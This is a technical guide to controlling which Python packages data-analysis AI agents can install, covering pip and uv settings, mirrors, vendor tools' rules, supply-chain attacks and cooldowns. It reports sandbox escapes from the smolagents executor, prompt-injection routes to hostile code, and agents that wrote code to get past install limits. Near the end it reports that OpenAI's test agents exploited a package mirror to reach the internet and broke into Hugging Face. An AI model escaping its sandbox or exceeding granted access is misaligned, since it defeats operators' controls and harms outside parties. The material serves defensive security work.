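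- The default registry always has the lowest priority. If the operator makes the mirror the default and a project file adds PyPI, uv will look on PyPI first, even for approved packages.
- When a registry returns the code 404, meaning "not found", uv always continues to the next one. If the operator adds the mirror but leaves PyPI as the default, uv will look for every package missing from the mirror on PyPI.

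If a mirror returned 403 ("forbidden"), uv would stop unless it was configured to ignore that code. Blocking PyPI at the network solves both problems without relying on uv's settings.

### Names, versions and hashes

Approval by name alone would have admitted the malicious litellm releases, so each entry also needs a version. But a version does not fully identify the file. If two registries offer the same version, pip treats the copies as interchangeable, so an attacker's registry could supply a different file labelled with the approved version of statsmodels. Checking the file's hash would detect the substitution.

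pip can enforce hashes itself. In hash-checking mode, the requirements file must give an exact version and at least one hash for each package. pip's documentation calls this "all-or-nothing": a single hash in the file turns the mode on for every package, and pip stops with an error if a dependency isn't listed and hashed. Otherwise, an attacker could put malicious code in whichever package had no hash.

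PyPI also publishes a hash for each file, but pip uses it only to detect download errors. Hash-checking mode requires the approved hashes to be stored locally, because anyone who could replace a file on PyPI might also replace the hash published there.

One version of a package can need several hashes, because packages such as numpy publish different wheels for Windows and Linux. If all the sandboxes run Linux, the operator can approve only the Linux wheel.

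Hash-checking confirms that a package matches a hash in the requirements file, but not that anyone approved the package. An agent that could write its own requirements file could list Package X with a correct hash, and pip would install it. Step 6 therefore puts the requirements file where the agent can't write to it. The program must also refuse the `--no-require-hashes` option, added in pip 26.2, which makes pip check only packages that have a hash.

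### Constraints files, wheels and lockfiles

PyPA explains that a constraints file controls only which version of a package pip installs, not whether pip installs it, so the file can't serve as an allowlist even though it lists packages and versions. If an operator's constraints file fixes the versions of pandas and statsmodels, a request for statsmodels gets the listed version, but the file does not block a request for Package X, which it doesn't list.

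The two have become easier to combine. Pip 26.1 can take hashes from a constraints file for requests that give no version, according to Stéphane's *Announcement*. If the operator also makes hashes compulsory, pip should refuse any package without an entry, which would turn the constraints file into an allowlist. The allowlist would still work only if the agent could not change pip's options.

When pip builds a package from source, it runs the build tools in a separate environment. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 says that ordinary constraints files no longer apply there. An operator who permits source builds therefore needs another file to control those tools' versions.

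Accepting only wheels avoids the problem, but installation fails if a package has no suitable wheel. The installer pnpm has a less strict rule, described in its *Python dependencies*. It keeps an allowlist of build tools, skips any tool not on it, and shows the approval the user would have to add.

A lockfile is closer to a true allowlist. It records the exact result of resolving a project's dependencies, so that later installations use the same files. Python's standard format, defined in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, contains an array of "all packages that may be installed". Each wheel has its own entry with at least one hash, which the installer must check. The file can also record which packages depend on which, but installers must not use that information during installation, so they install only what the file lists.

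A lockfile may include source code from a local folder or a code repository, which the installer has to build. An operator should exclude these entries to keep build tools from running during installation. pip 26.1 can install from lockfiles, but the feature is new, and its developers describe it as experimental and may change or remove it.

A lockfile records package choices without evaluating them, so if an agent picks the packages and then creates the lockfile, it will include any bad choices. To use a lockfile as an allowlist, the operator has to review it before the agent starts. A lockfile also holds only one version of each package for a given environment, so it suits a weekly sales report better than a service that answers questions from many users. For such a service, the operator would probably keep a longer approved list and have step 4 select from it.

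### What a curated mirror adds

A curated mirror lets the operator apply one list to every sandbox instead of configuring each installer. Posit's *Curated PyPI Sources* describes a service that offers data-science teams chosen packages and versions from the more than 400,000 packages on PyPI. Posit recommends it for regulated settings that allow only verified packages.

Operators can build their own filtered PyPI mirror with bandersnatch, a program that copies PyPI. bandersnatch's *Mirror filtering* explains how to restrict the copy to named packages, particular versions, or the contents of existing requirements files. bandersnatch normalises the package names automatically. Other filters can exclude pre-release versions or certain file types, such as source distributions.

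Small configuration mistakes can defeat these filters. A filter does nothing until the operator enables it, so a carefully written allowlist may have no effect. An allowlist's effect also depends on which filters are enabled. In one of bandersnatch's examples, a filter excludes projects larger than 1 GB and the allowlist names numpy. With only the size filter enabled, the mirror copies every project under 1 GB, plus numpy whatever its size. If the operator also enables the allowlist filter, the mirror copies only projects that are on the list and under 1 GB.

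devpi, another program for running a private registry, has a similar trap. In its documentation, an administrator limits the package pip to version 6.0, and every other package on PyPI remains available. To block the rest, the administrator must add an entry consisting of an asterisk. An operator who tested only the listed packages would see the right versions and might not notice that everything else was open. A better test is to request a harmless package that isn't on the list and confirm that the request fails.

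Filters that save disk space can cause failures too. For example, bandersnatch can keep only the latest few releases of each project, but according to its documentation, this can break requirements. If the operator has approved an older version of statsmodels, that version may disappear from the mirror while its entry remains on the allowlist.

### Why permitting PyPI's host is not a package allowlist

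To let pip use PyPI from a sandbox with a domain allowlist, an operator permits pypi.org, which holds the package index, and files.pythonhosted.org, which holds the files. If an agent requests Package X on Monday, before anyone has registered it, the install fails. If an attacker registers the package that night, the same request can succeed on Tuesday without any change to the allowlist.

| What the sandbox can reach | Monday's request | Tuesday's request |
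|---|---|---|
| PyPI's two hosts | No match | Installs the attacker's package |
| An internal registry that forwards unknown names to PyPI | No match | Installs the attacker's package |
| A mirror that holds only approved packages | No match | No match |
| No hosts, with a fixed image | No connection | No connection |

All four arrangements appear to work on Monday. The domain allowlist for PyPI fails on Tuesday, despite working as configured, because the attacker's package comes from a permitted host. Caching offers little protection. PyPI's responses are set to be cached for ten minutes, so pip 26.2 may not find a new package immediately, but a newly created sandbox would probably have no cached responses.

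An internal registry can have the same weakness as PyPI. Astral notes that some private registries, including GitLab's, forward requests to PyPI if the installer hasn't logged in. An operator who permitted only the company's own registry could therefore still expose the agent to every package on PyPI.

An operator with a mirror still needs a domain allowlist to keep the agent from installing packages from elsewhere and to limit where a malicious package could send the sales file.

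## Which rules do current data-analysis tools apply?

Few current tools have an install allowlist of individually approved packages. Some offer a fixed set of libraries and no way to add more. Others let the agent install packages and restrict only the internet hosts it can reach, which usually leaves all of PyPI open. Libraries for building agents tend to check the code's imports or actions instead.

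Most vendors don't date their documentation, and the rules can change within months. An operator should therefore check a rule again before relying on it, even if it was current in late 2026.

### Fixed sets of libraries

Google's *Code execution* describes a tool that lets Gemini models write and run Python. As of late 2026 it offers 37 libraries, including pandas, scikit-learn and TensorFlow, and users can't install their own. When code fails, the model can rewrite it up to five times. The list doesn't include statsmodels, so the shop owner's script would stop at its second import, and the model would have to build the forecast with something else, such as scikit-learn. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a separate sandbox for business customers, which also has a fixed list.

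Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API work under a similar rule. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists 28 libraries as of late 2026, and the container that runs the code has no internet access, so it cannot install more. The list includes statsmodels, so the forecast would run, but without the holiday calendar. More than half of the 28 libraries read or write files such as PDFs and spreadsheets, so the set suits office reports better than unusual statistical analysis.

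Python in Excel runs Python code in spreadsheet cells, whether a person or a model wrote it. Its libraries come from Anaconda, a company that distributes Python packages. Microsoft's *Open-source libraries and Python in Excel* lists 27 of them as of late 2026, and five, including pandas and statsmodels, load automatically. Microsoft calls the 27 a subset and refers readers to Anaconda, whose *Python in Excel* gives a total of more than 400 curated packages. The libraries can't make network requests or read files on the user's computer, which would limit the damage if one turned out to be malicious.

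### Assistants that can install packages

By January 2026, ChatGPT could install packages in the container where it runs code. Willison (2026), a software developer, described tests of this container in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. On January 26, the container could not make ordinary internet requests, but its settings pointed pip and npm to a server inside OpenAI's network that supplied the packages. Installation also worked in a free account. Willison could find no official documentation of the feature.

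There is little sign that the server held an allowlist. Willison's shorter note from the same day, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, calls such servers "curated", but neither post describes how anyone selected the packages. The Python server's address included `pypi-public`. When Willison asked for a fun npm package, ChatGPT installed one that draws a talking cow in text characters. A server that supplies such a package probably forwards most requests to the public registry, and so would be no stricter than the registry.

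Willison's late-August post *Understanding ChatGPT Work* says that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a newer product for larger tasks, on July 9. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the product has unrestricted internet access and that OpenAI had not explained how it defends the product against prompt injection. Chico State's guide for staff and students, *ChatGPT Work*, confirms that the code runs with internet access. If nothing filters that access, the agent can install any package from PyPI or any other site.

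OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* states that in eligible business and university workspaces, members with the default role have access to Work unless an owner or administrator turns it off. An organisation that never changed its settings could therefore have gone from installs through OpenAI's server in January to open internet access by August.

The Claude app's allowlist has 16 domains as of late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*. They belong to GitHub, Anthropic's services, Ubuntu's software archives, and package registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust. Anthropic calls the registries "approved", but it has approved only the hosts, not the packages on them. Allowing GitHub widens the choice further, because anyone can publish code there that pip can install.

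Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can choose one of four settings:

- No network access, which leaves only the pre-installed packages.
- Package managers only, which permits the listed domains.
- Package managers plus any domains the owner adds.
- All domains except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist.

Network access is on by default for individual plans and off for Enterprise plans. For Team plans, one passage of the documentation gives the default as off and another gives it as package managers only, so an owner has to check the setting. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with no access and add more as they gain confidence. Turning off network access doesn't close the connections to outside services that users have added through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software.

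According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, in late 2026 analysis code in Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, can reach only domains on an allowlist. Members can add domains and turn off most of the built-in domain groups, but they cannot turn off the group that supplies packages. A separate blocklist bars anonymous file-upload sites and other common places to send stolen data, and nobody can remove its entries.

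An organisation that uses Claude Science can also replace PyPI with its own package mirror. A mirror that holds only approved packages comes close to a true install allowlist, but members can add PyPI back unless the organisation manages the domain list, and GitHub stays reachable unless the organisation switches it off.

Codex is a coding agent that can also analyse data. As of late 2026, the cloud version blocks the agent's internet access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A user who turns access on can start from an empty allowlist, permit every domain, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset contains 71 domains, the same number Willison's *Codex agent internet access* reported when OpenAI introduced the feature in June 2025.

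The preset goes well beyond registries, with entries such as `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `azure.com`. The entries presumably cover subdomains, since pip could not otherwise download files from PyPI. Willison warned that any of the 71 domains might provide a way to send data out. Users can reduce that risk by allowing only the types of request that fetch data, but this doesn't restrict packages, because pip downloads them with the same type of request.

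Codex runs a setup script with full internet access before the agent starts. An operator can use the script to install approved libraries and then leave the agent offline, which has much the same effect as a fixed image. The domain allowlist doesn't apply to the script, so a mistaken package name in it could still install malware.

Codex's "unrestricted" option may also limit which hosts Codex can reach. *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that Codex could reach only common package hosts even with full access. This is weak evidence because it comes from one user and concerns an environment variable that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention.

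### Lists that an administrator writes

Snowflake, a cloud platform where companies store data and run Python functions on it, comes closest to the install allowlist of the earlier sections. As of late 2026, Snowflake's *Packages policies* describes a policy with both an allowlist and a blocklist. Snowflake checks all the packages a function needs when someone creates the function and again when it runs. The query fails unless the policy permits all of them. When a package is on both lists, the blocklist takes precedence, so an administrator could approve litellm by name and block only its malicious releases.

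Snowflake's packages policy restricts nothing until an administrator changes it. According to Snowflake's *CREATE PACKAGES POLICY*, the allowlist starts as an asterisk, which permits every package, and the blocklist starts empty. Snowflake's *Using third-party packages* explains that all users also have access to a shared repository of PyPI packages by default.

To narrow the allowlist, the administrator must list the Python version and every dependency. In Snowflake's example, numpy resolves to 30 entries, including Python and general-purpose components such as OpenSSL. A built-in function produces the list.

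Version limits are easy to get wrong. An entry can contain only one limit, so an administrator who wants versions between 1.0 and 1.5 must put the lower limit in the allowlist and the upper limit in the blocklist. The documentation's example is meant to permit only versions below 1.5, but it blocks only those above 1.5, so it also permits version 1.5.

For most functions, a third list applies only at creation, so an administrator can keep a library out of new functions while existing reports that use it continue to run. Snowflake also checks temporary functions against this list when they run.

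Snowflake's policy covers packages from Anaconda and from Snowflake's PyPI repository. It appears not to cover packages that users import from files they have uploaded to Snowflake.

Databricks, another data platform, has a stricter default, but it covers only Java libraries and scripts that run when a group of computers starts up. Databricks' *Allowlist libraries and init scripts on compute with standard access mode* describes an allowlist that, as of late 2026, starts empty and can't be turned off, and that only people with a particular privilege can add to. The allowlist has no entry type for PyPI packages, and the documentation doesn't explain what rule applies to them, so the empty default gives little information about what an agent writing Python could install.

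The Databricks allowlist can also include storage locations whose contents nobody has checked. An administrator can approve a file that doesn't exist yet, and anyone who can write to an approved location can change the code in it. Databricks therefore recommends making these locations read-only. An approved folder path without a final slash also matches other folders whose names begin the same way, so approving `/prod-libraries` would also approve `/prod-libraries-test`.

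### Agent libraries that check the code

The smolagents component that runs code locally, called the local executor, allows imports of only a few standard-library modules by default, such as `math`, `random` and `datetime`. To let the agent use pandas, a developer has to add it through the `additional_authorized_imports` option. Hugging Face explains the option in its reference for version 1.25, which was one release behind in late 2026, but doesn't list the default modules there. It describes the local executor as suitable for untrusted code, although researchers have found vulnerabilities in it.

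QDash, a system for working with calibration data from quantum chips, has a stricter import allowlist. QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution* lists 18 permitted modules as of late 2026, including pandas, numpy, parts of scipy and the charting library Plotly, but not statsmodels. QDash checks a script's syntax tree before running it, then checks each import again during execution, which could catch a module name that the script builds as it runs.

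An import allowlist can interfere with a permitted library by blocking modules that the library loads internally. For example, Python's `datetime` module loads `_strptime` when a script converts text to a date. QDash's developers had to list `_strptime` separately, although analysts would not think to import it themselves.

QDash combines this allowlist with blocklists that bar nine attributes used for introspection and several built-in functions, including `open`, which opens files. Pandas has its own functions for reading and writing files, though, and the documentation describes no check on those. The script runs inside QDash's server process, so a script that escaped the checks would already be inside the server. QDash limits the script to five seconds but sets no memory limit, because that limit would apply to the whole server.

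*safepyrun* (Howard, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Version 0.2.11 of this Python library, released on November 5, 2026, lets a model's code run in the user's Python process and import most installed libraries. It blocks only a few imports, such as `socket`, which opens network connections. Its allowlist instead covers actions that affect something outside the calculation. By default, the code can read any file the user can, but it can write only to the current folder and the temporary folder. The code can't start programs or use the network except through functions that the user has marked as trusted.

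These defaults would stop an ordinary `pip install`, which needs to start a new program and use the network, but they would not prevent the forecasting script from overwriting the sales file if the file was in the current folder. The library also rejects any script that defines a function or a class. This would probably block many harmless scripts, since models often organise longer scripts into functions.

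Safepyrun requires separate permission for compiled code because Python's audit hooks can miss what that code does. It already permits NumPy, Matplotlib and the core of pandas, but a user may have to approve other libraries with compiled parts. Howard warns that safepyrun "does not protect against a determined adversary" and intends it to guard against a model's mistakes.

### Comparing the defaults

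| Tool and date | What the rule lists | Default for an unlisted item | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini code execution, late 2026 | 37 packages | Unavailable | Google |
| Claude API code execution, late 2026 | 28 packages | Unavailable | Anthropic |
| Python in Excel, late 2026 | More than 400 packages | Unavailable | Microsoft and Anaconda |
| ChatGPT container, January 2026 | No published list; OpenAI's server supplied packages | Unknown | OpenAI |
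| ChatGPT Work, August 2026 | No known list | Apparently permitted | Nobody, but workspace owners and administrators can turn Work off |
| Claude app, late 2026 | 16 domains | Host blocked, but any package on a listed host permitted | Team and Enterprise owners |
| Claude Science, late 2026 | Permitted domains and blocked domains | Host blocked | Members or their organisation; nobody can shorten the blocklist |
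| Codex in the cloud, late 2026 | Domains, with a preset of 71 | Host blocked; the agent starts offline | Whoever configures the environment |
| Snowflake, late 2026 | Permitted packages and blocked packages | Permitted until an administrator narrows the allowlist | Roles with rights over the policy |
| Databricks, late 2026 | Java libraries and start-up scripts | Refused; no stated rule for PyPI packages | Holders of the allowlist privilege |
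| smolagents 1.25, local executor | Modules | Refused | The developer who sets up the agent |
| QDash, late 2026 | 18 modules | Refused | QDash's developers |
| safepyrun 0.2.11, November 2026 | Permitted actions and a few blocked modules | Import permitted; outside action refused | The user |

Internet access rules vary by product, so an operator can't infer them from the model's name. Claude has no internet access through the API, can reach 16 domains in the app, and more in Claude Science. OpenAI's products range from Codex, which starts offline, to ChatGPT Work, which apparently has open internet access.

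The hosted tools that refuse unlisted packages mostly do so by blocking network access. When access is turned on, their default lists specify which hosts the agent can reach, and the agent chooses which packages to install from them. Snowflake can refuse individual packages, but only after an administrator has written the list. None of the tools' documentation mentions checking a package against OSV's malware records before an agent installs it, or holding back releases that are only a few days old, though some companies may do so without publishing it.

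The published library lists for Gemini, the Claude API and Python in Excel also give names without versions. A customer can see that pandas is available but can't tell from the list whether the installed release has a known flaw, or how soon the company would replace it.

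## What gets past an install allowlist?

Even an install allowlist with exact versions and hashes controls only which outside files pip can install. An approved library may be powerful enough to do harm by itself, and the next release of a trusted package may be malicious. The agent can also write its own version of code that it wasn't allowed to install, or attack the mirror that supplies the packages.

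### Approved libraries can do harm

The forecasting script needs pandas to read the sales file, but pandas can also read other files, write new ones and download tables from the web. It can load pickle files too, which can run an attacker's code. The allowlist has one entry for the whole library, so an operator who approves pandas for one use approves it for all of them.

Working for the security company NCC Group, Williams (2025) showed in *Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent limited to permitted libraries can still read and write files. Williams tested the smolagents local executor with an import allowlist copied from an example in Hugging Face's course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had signed up for. The list permitted pandas, numpy and `json`, but not `os`. Williams asked the agent to read Python files on the computer's disk and then create a new file, using only permitted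 libraries. The agent read and wrote files in some tests, but not all. An attacker who controlled part of the prompt could use the same method to read secrets or overwrite the agent's own program.

Some developers also authorise requests, the library for fetching web pages. According to the security company Miggo, the local executor doesn't check which addresses a script contacts through it, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-2654. A script could therefore reach internal services that are closed to the public internet, including the one that gives a cloud server its temporary credentials. Miggo lists no fixed version and treats every release up to 1.24.0 as vulnerable. The import allowlist still works as intended in this case, because the developer has approved the library that the script uses.

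Researchers have also found ways to escape the executor's limits. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* reports that attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host computer, even though the executor checked scripts before and during execution. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) describes a second escape, CVE-2025-9959, which worked until version 1.21.0 because the checks on Python's introspection attributes were incomplete. An attacker would need a prompt injection to make the model write the hostile code. JFrog's demonstration authorised no extra modules, so a shorter import allowlist would not have prevented the escape.

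Like module blocklists, these checks have the weakness of running in the same Python process as the code they restrict. The operating system can enforce limits from outside that process. Every library has to go through it to open a file or a network connection, so one rule covers pandas, requests and any code that has escaped the executor.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that confines a Linux program to named folders and network destinations. For the forecast, an operator could let the script read the sales file and the installed libraries, write to one output folder, and make no network connections. Pandas could still read the sales file but not the agent's own program, and the requests library could not reach an internal service.

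An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so a sandbox that starts slowly delays its work. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker, a common container system. These figures don't measure how well Sandlock withstands an attack. Its design assumes that attackers can't exploit the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers depend on the same assumption because they share the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own.

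JFrog advises developers not to use the local executor at all. Williams would keep it for development and use containers or remote sandboxes in production.

### A trusted package can turn malicious

The litellm hijack of March 2026 spread quickly because many users had not pinned a version. People downloaded the malicious releases about 780 times a minute, compared with litellm's usual rate of about 1,700. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

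PyPI's total for the malicious litellm releases was more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) links to a lower count by Daniel Hnyk, who found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The counts differ largely because they are based on different estimates of how long the releases were available. Hnyk also found that 2,337 packages depended on litellm and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. An operator who approved one of those packages might have had to approve litellm as well.

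Attackers compromised litellm again in October. They used stolen GitHub access tokens to push and approve malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which gets about 192,000 downloads a month. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, the first appeared at 20:35 UTC and stole credentials whenever Python started. SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later. By 21:08 PyPI no longer offered that release, but the attacker published another, which SafeDep flagged within four minutes. The next day, nobody knew how many people had installed either release.

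Pinning agent-framework to its last clean version, 1.26.0, would have kept out both releases. But an account created on the day of the attack could still publish to four packages that agent-framework installs, and version 1.26.0 accepts any release of those four below 2.0. If the attacker had published a malicious release in that range, a new installation of 1.26.0 would have included it. The operator therefore has to pin every transitive dependency too, preferably with a hash.

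The same problem can affect a script that a reviewer has already approved. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a script for agents names a package without a version. At the time of the review, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the unchanged script installs it on its next run. Pinning the version would prevent this with almost no extra work for the script's author.

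### Malicious releases with valid provenance

A provenance test that accepts only releases with a build attestation would not have worked for agent-framework, because Microsoft's clean release had no attestation either.

Other malicious releases have had valid attestations. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind a standard for build provenance, explains that the attackers got their code into TanStack's own build process and stole the short-lived token it used to publish. The attestations had genuine signatures and accurately recorded the repository and workflow, but the attackers had compromised the build itself.

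TanStack was not the only such case. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined npm's malware advisories since April 2023 and found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through a project's trusted publisher. A trusted publisher is an automated build workflow that the registry allows to publish without a maintainer's password or token. In 2024, two malicious releases of ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, also came through the project's own workflow.

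Registries can also make mistakes about whom to trust. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm identified a trusted publisher's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. The security company Bloom found that this exposed more than 1,500 packages to attackers, who would not have needed to steal credentials. GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

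Provenance still helps against impostors, since an attacker who builds a package elsewhere can't produce an attestation from the genuine repository. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, which build packages from the same source code on their own machines. A break-in at the project's build service doesn't affect those copies, so an operator could fill a mirror with a rebuilder's packages. Rebuilding doesn't help if the source code is malicious.

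### Waiting before accepting a new release

Hashes protect an operator who keeps the same files, but the operator will eventually want newer versions, and one of those could be malicious. A cooldown delays the installation of new releases, which gives other people time to find the problem first.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Santos-Grueiro, which reconstructed 12 cases from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten cases were on npm and two on PyPI. They involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The study also tested a pnpm option that refuses a release if its provenance is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package.

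| Rule | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Refuse a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one | 17 |
| Wait one day | 36 |
| Wait seven days | 40 |
| Wait one day and refuse weaker provenance | 41 |

The longest that any of the releases is known to have stayed online was two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one. The release that got past the seven-day wait has no known removal time. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past the provenance rule by adding provenance of their own, so the rule may be less useful in combination than it looks.

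These results probably overstate how well cooldowns work, because the study leaves out malware that has not yet been detected and attacks that went through a project's own build process.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's finding that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents in which waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. The reviews are not fully independent, since GitHub's and Santos-Grueiro's both include well-known attacks such as those on the JavaScript packages axios and ua-parser-js. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for dependency updates, now waits three days by default before proposing an update, unless the update fixes a security flaw.

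A cooldown works only if somebody examines the release while others wait to install it. PyPI learned of the litellm malware from users, whose reports might have come later if everyone had waited. SafeDep found the agent-framework malware by scanning the files, which doesn't require anyone to install them.

Before GitHub changed its default, few projects had chosen to delay updates to new releases. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 adopted a cooldown in the first ten months it was available. Seven days was the most common setting. The study did not measure whether those projects were safer.

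Operators also need to check whether their installer enforces the cooldown strictly. By default, pnpm applies a one-day cooldown but accepts a younger release when no older one satisfies the request. If the user sets the cooldown explicitly, recent versions of pnpm refuse the younger release.

### The cost of delayed security fixes

A cooldown also delays releases that fix security flaws, and attackers can now exploit a flaw very quickly. In August 2026, the software developer Anil Madhavapeddy published a proposed fix for a flaw in a library that handles web traffic. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaw appeared in a live server's logs minutes later. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was.

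Dependabot's exemption for security updates reduces this problem, but it can apply only if a release is known to fix a flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined packages on Maven, a registry for Java. Of 332 fixes that developers had released without mentioning the vulnerability, 271 came out before the flaw was publicly recorded. Until then, a cooldown would have delayed them like any other update.

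In the same study, projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a fixed release, so three more days would make little difference to most of them. The delay would matter more to an operator who updates every day.

For a data-analysis agent, how urgent a flaw is depends on what the affected code does. A flaw in code that opens spreadsheets could be urgent, because anyone who can get a file to the agent can try to exploit it. A flaw in a library's web server matters much less if the sandbox accepts no connections.

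Operators can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but each exception should name one reviewed version. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, pnpm's provenance rule blocked axios 0.30.3, a genuine release that the maintainers had published by hand. A user who then exempted the whole package would also have let in version 0.30.4, which came from an attacker.

### The agent can write the code instead

If the allowlist blocked the holiday calendar, the model could write its own list of public holidays. The allowlist would not stop this, because the agent would not be installing anything.

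This can be good for security, since nobody can hijack a list of dates that the model typed into the script. But it also means an operator can't prevent a behaviour by refusing the packages that usually perform it. If the operator leaves every networking package off the allowlist, a script can still try to send the sales file to an outside server, because Python's standard library can open network connections and the model can write any other code the script needs. Wang and Zheng make a similar point about blocking programs by name, which hostile code can evade by renaming the program or writing its own version.

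An agent can also copy code from a web page, a public repository or an uploaded file. If it pastes the contents of a malicious package into its script, the code can do the same damage as an installed copy, but there is no package name to look up in OSV and no file for pip to check against a hash. Prompt injection makes this easier for an attacker, who can put the code in text the model reads.

Even copied code that seems harmless can become a security risk. Suppose the agent copies a date-reading function from an open-source library into a script that runs every week. If the library's developers later fix a security flaw in that function, the script will keep the old version, and a scanner that checks only installed packages won't find the flaw.

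A script can also create a module. In one of Williams's tests, the agent used a data library to write a Python file to disk. A later script could import a file like that without going through pip, so an install allowlist would not stop it, though an import allowlist might.

It is unclear how often agents respond to a refusal in these ways. Where it matters, the operator has to restrict what the code can do instead of which packages it uses. Sandlock can tighten its limits partway through a task, so the operator could let the agent reach a package mirror during installation, then remove all network access before the generated script runs. The restriction would apply whether the script's code came from pandas, the model or a web page.

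### The mirror can become a way out

A mirror takes requests from untrusted code in the sandbox, and many mirrors also connect to the internet to fetch packages. A flaw in the mirror can therefore give the sandbox a route to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used flaws in the company's package mirror to reach the internet during cybersecurity tests, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an early attempt had failed in May, when an agent could not open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task.

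The spreadsheet attempt is more worrying for operators of data-analysis agents because the task had nothing to do with hacking. But it happened during training, and the July agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, using Codex's normal software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to attack such systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

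An allowlist of packages on the mirror would not have stopped these agents, since they attacked the mirror's own software. OpenAI made its first repairs on July 5 and 6, after an earlier break-in to the mirror. It stopped giving new workloads a shared login for the mirror, blocked the parts of the mirror known to be vulnerable, and limited the kinds of request agents could send. Within days, agents found a separate flaw and got out.

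OpenAI then made broader changes that don't depend on the mirror being free of flaws. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach, so that none of them can be used to bypass those controls. High-risk code can't reach the internet directly or through another system, although some of it can use a service that supplies cached web content.

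A smaller operator could apply the same principle by splitting the mirror across two machines. One would download and check the packages, and the other, a read-only server with no internet access, would supply them to the sandboxes. An agent that broke into the second machine would still be unable to reach the internet. A fixed image avoids the problem because the sandbox needs no mirror while the agent works.

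### How much does a list add to strong isolation?

Isolation helps with many of these problems, so an operator might reasonably rely on it and worry less about packages. If the litellm malware had run in one of Pigment's offline sandboxes, it would have had no credentials to steal and no way to send anything out.

Isolation also limits what unreported malware and the agent's own code can do. The operator doesn't have to review the holiday calendar package or keep up with new versions of pandas, and isolation doesn't reject harmless packages. Stinner, NVIDIA's red team and Williams all recommend isolation for running untrusted code.

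The difficulty is getting packages into the sandbox. Without network access, the agent can use only the packages in a fixed image, which is itself an allowlist. If the agent can download packages during the analysis, the sandbox has a connection that malware could try to use.

An operator can avoid this choice by separating installation from analysis. The agent first installs the packages it needs in a sandbox that has access to PyPI but doesn't contain the sales file. The operator's software then cuts off the network, adds the file and runs the script. Malicious code in a package would have no data to steal during installation and no network access during the analysis. If the script then needed another library, the software would have to remove the file and start again in a fresh sandbox. This would slow the retry loop, but the agent could use any package on PyPI without an allowlist.

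### What isolation leaves open

Some tasks need network access. The shop owner might ask the agent to compare last month's sales with competitors' current prices. The agent then needs the private sales file, access to the web, and pages written by strangers. Those pages could contain a prompt injection with instructions to send the file to an attacker. Wang and Zheng observe that confining one sandbox can't remove this danger, because a legitimate step often needs all three. A domain allowlist limits where the agent can send data, but an attacker may still be able to receive it through a permitted service.

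Wang and Zheng propose splitting such a task into stages with different permissions. One stage could download the prices without access to the sales file, then pass them to a second stage that has the file but no network access. An instruction hidden in the prices might still change what the second stage does, but that stage couldn't send the sales figures out.

A malicious package can also do harm without sending data anywhere. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. According to GitHub, the code changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside any browser application that loaded it. The malicious versions stayed online for about two hours.

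A hijacked release of statsmodels could similarly raise every sales forecast by 20%. It would need no network access, credentials or forbidden files, so no sandbox rule would stop it. The shop owner might see a plausible chart and order too much stock.

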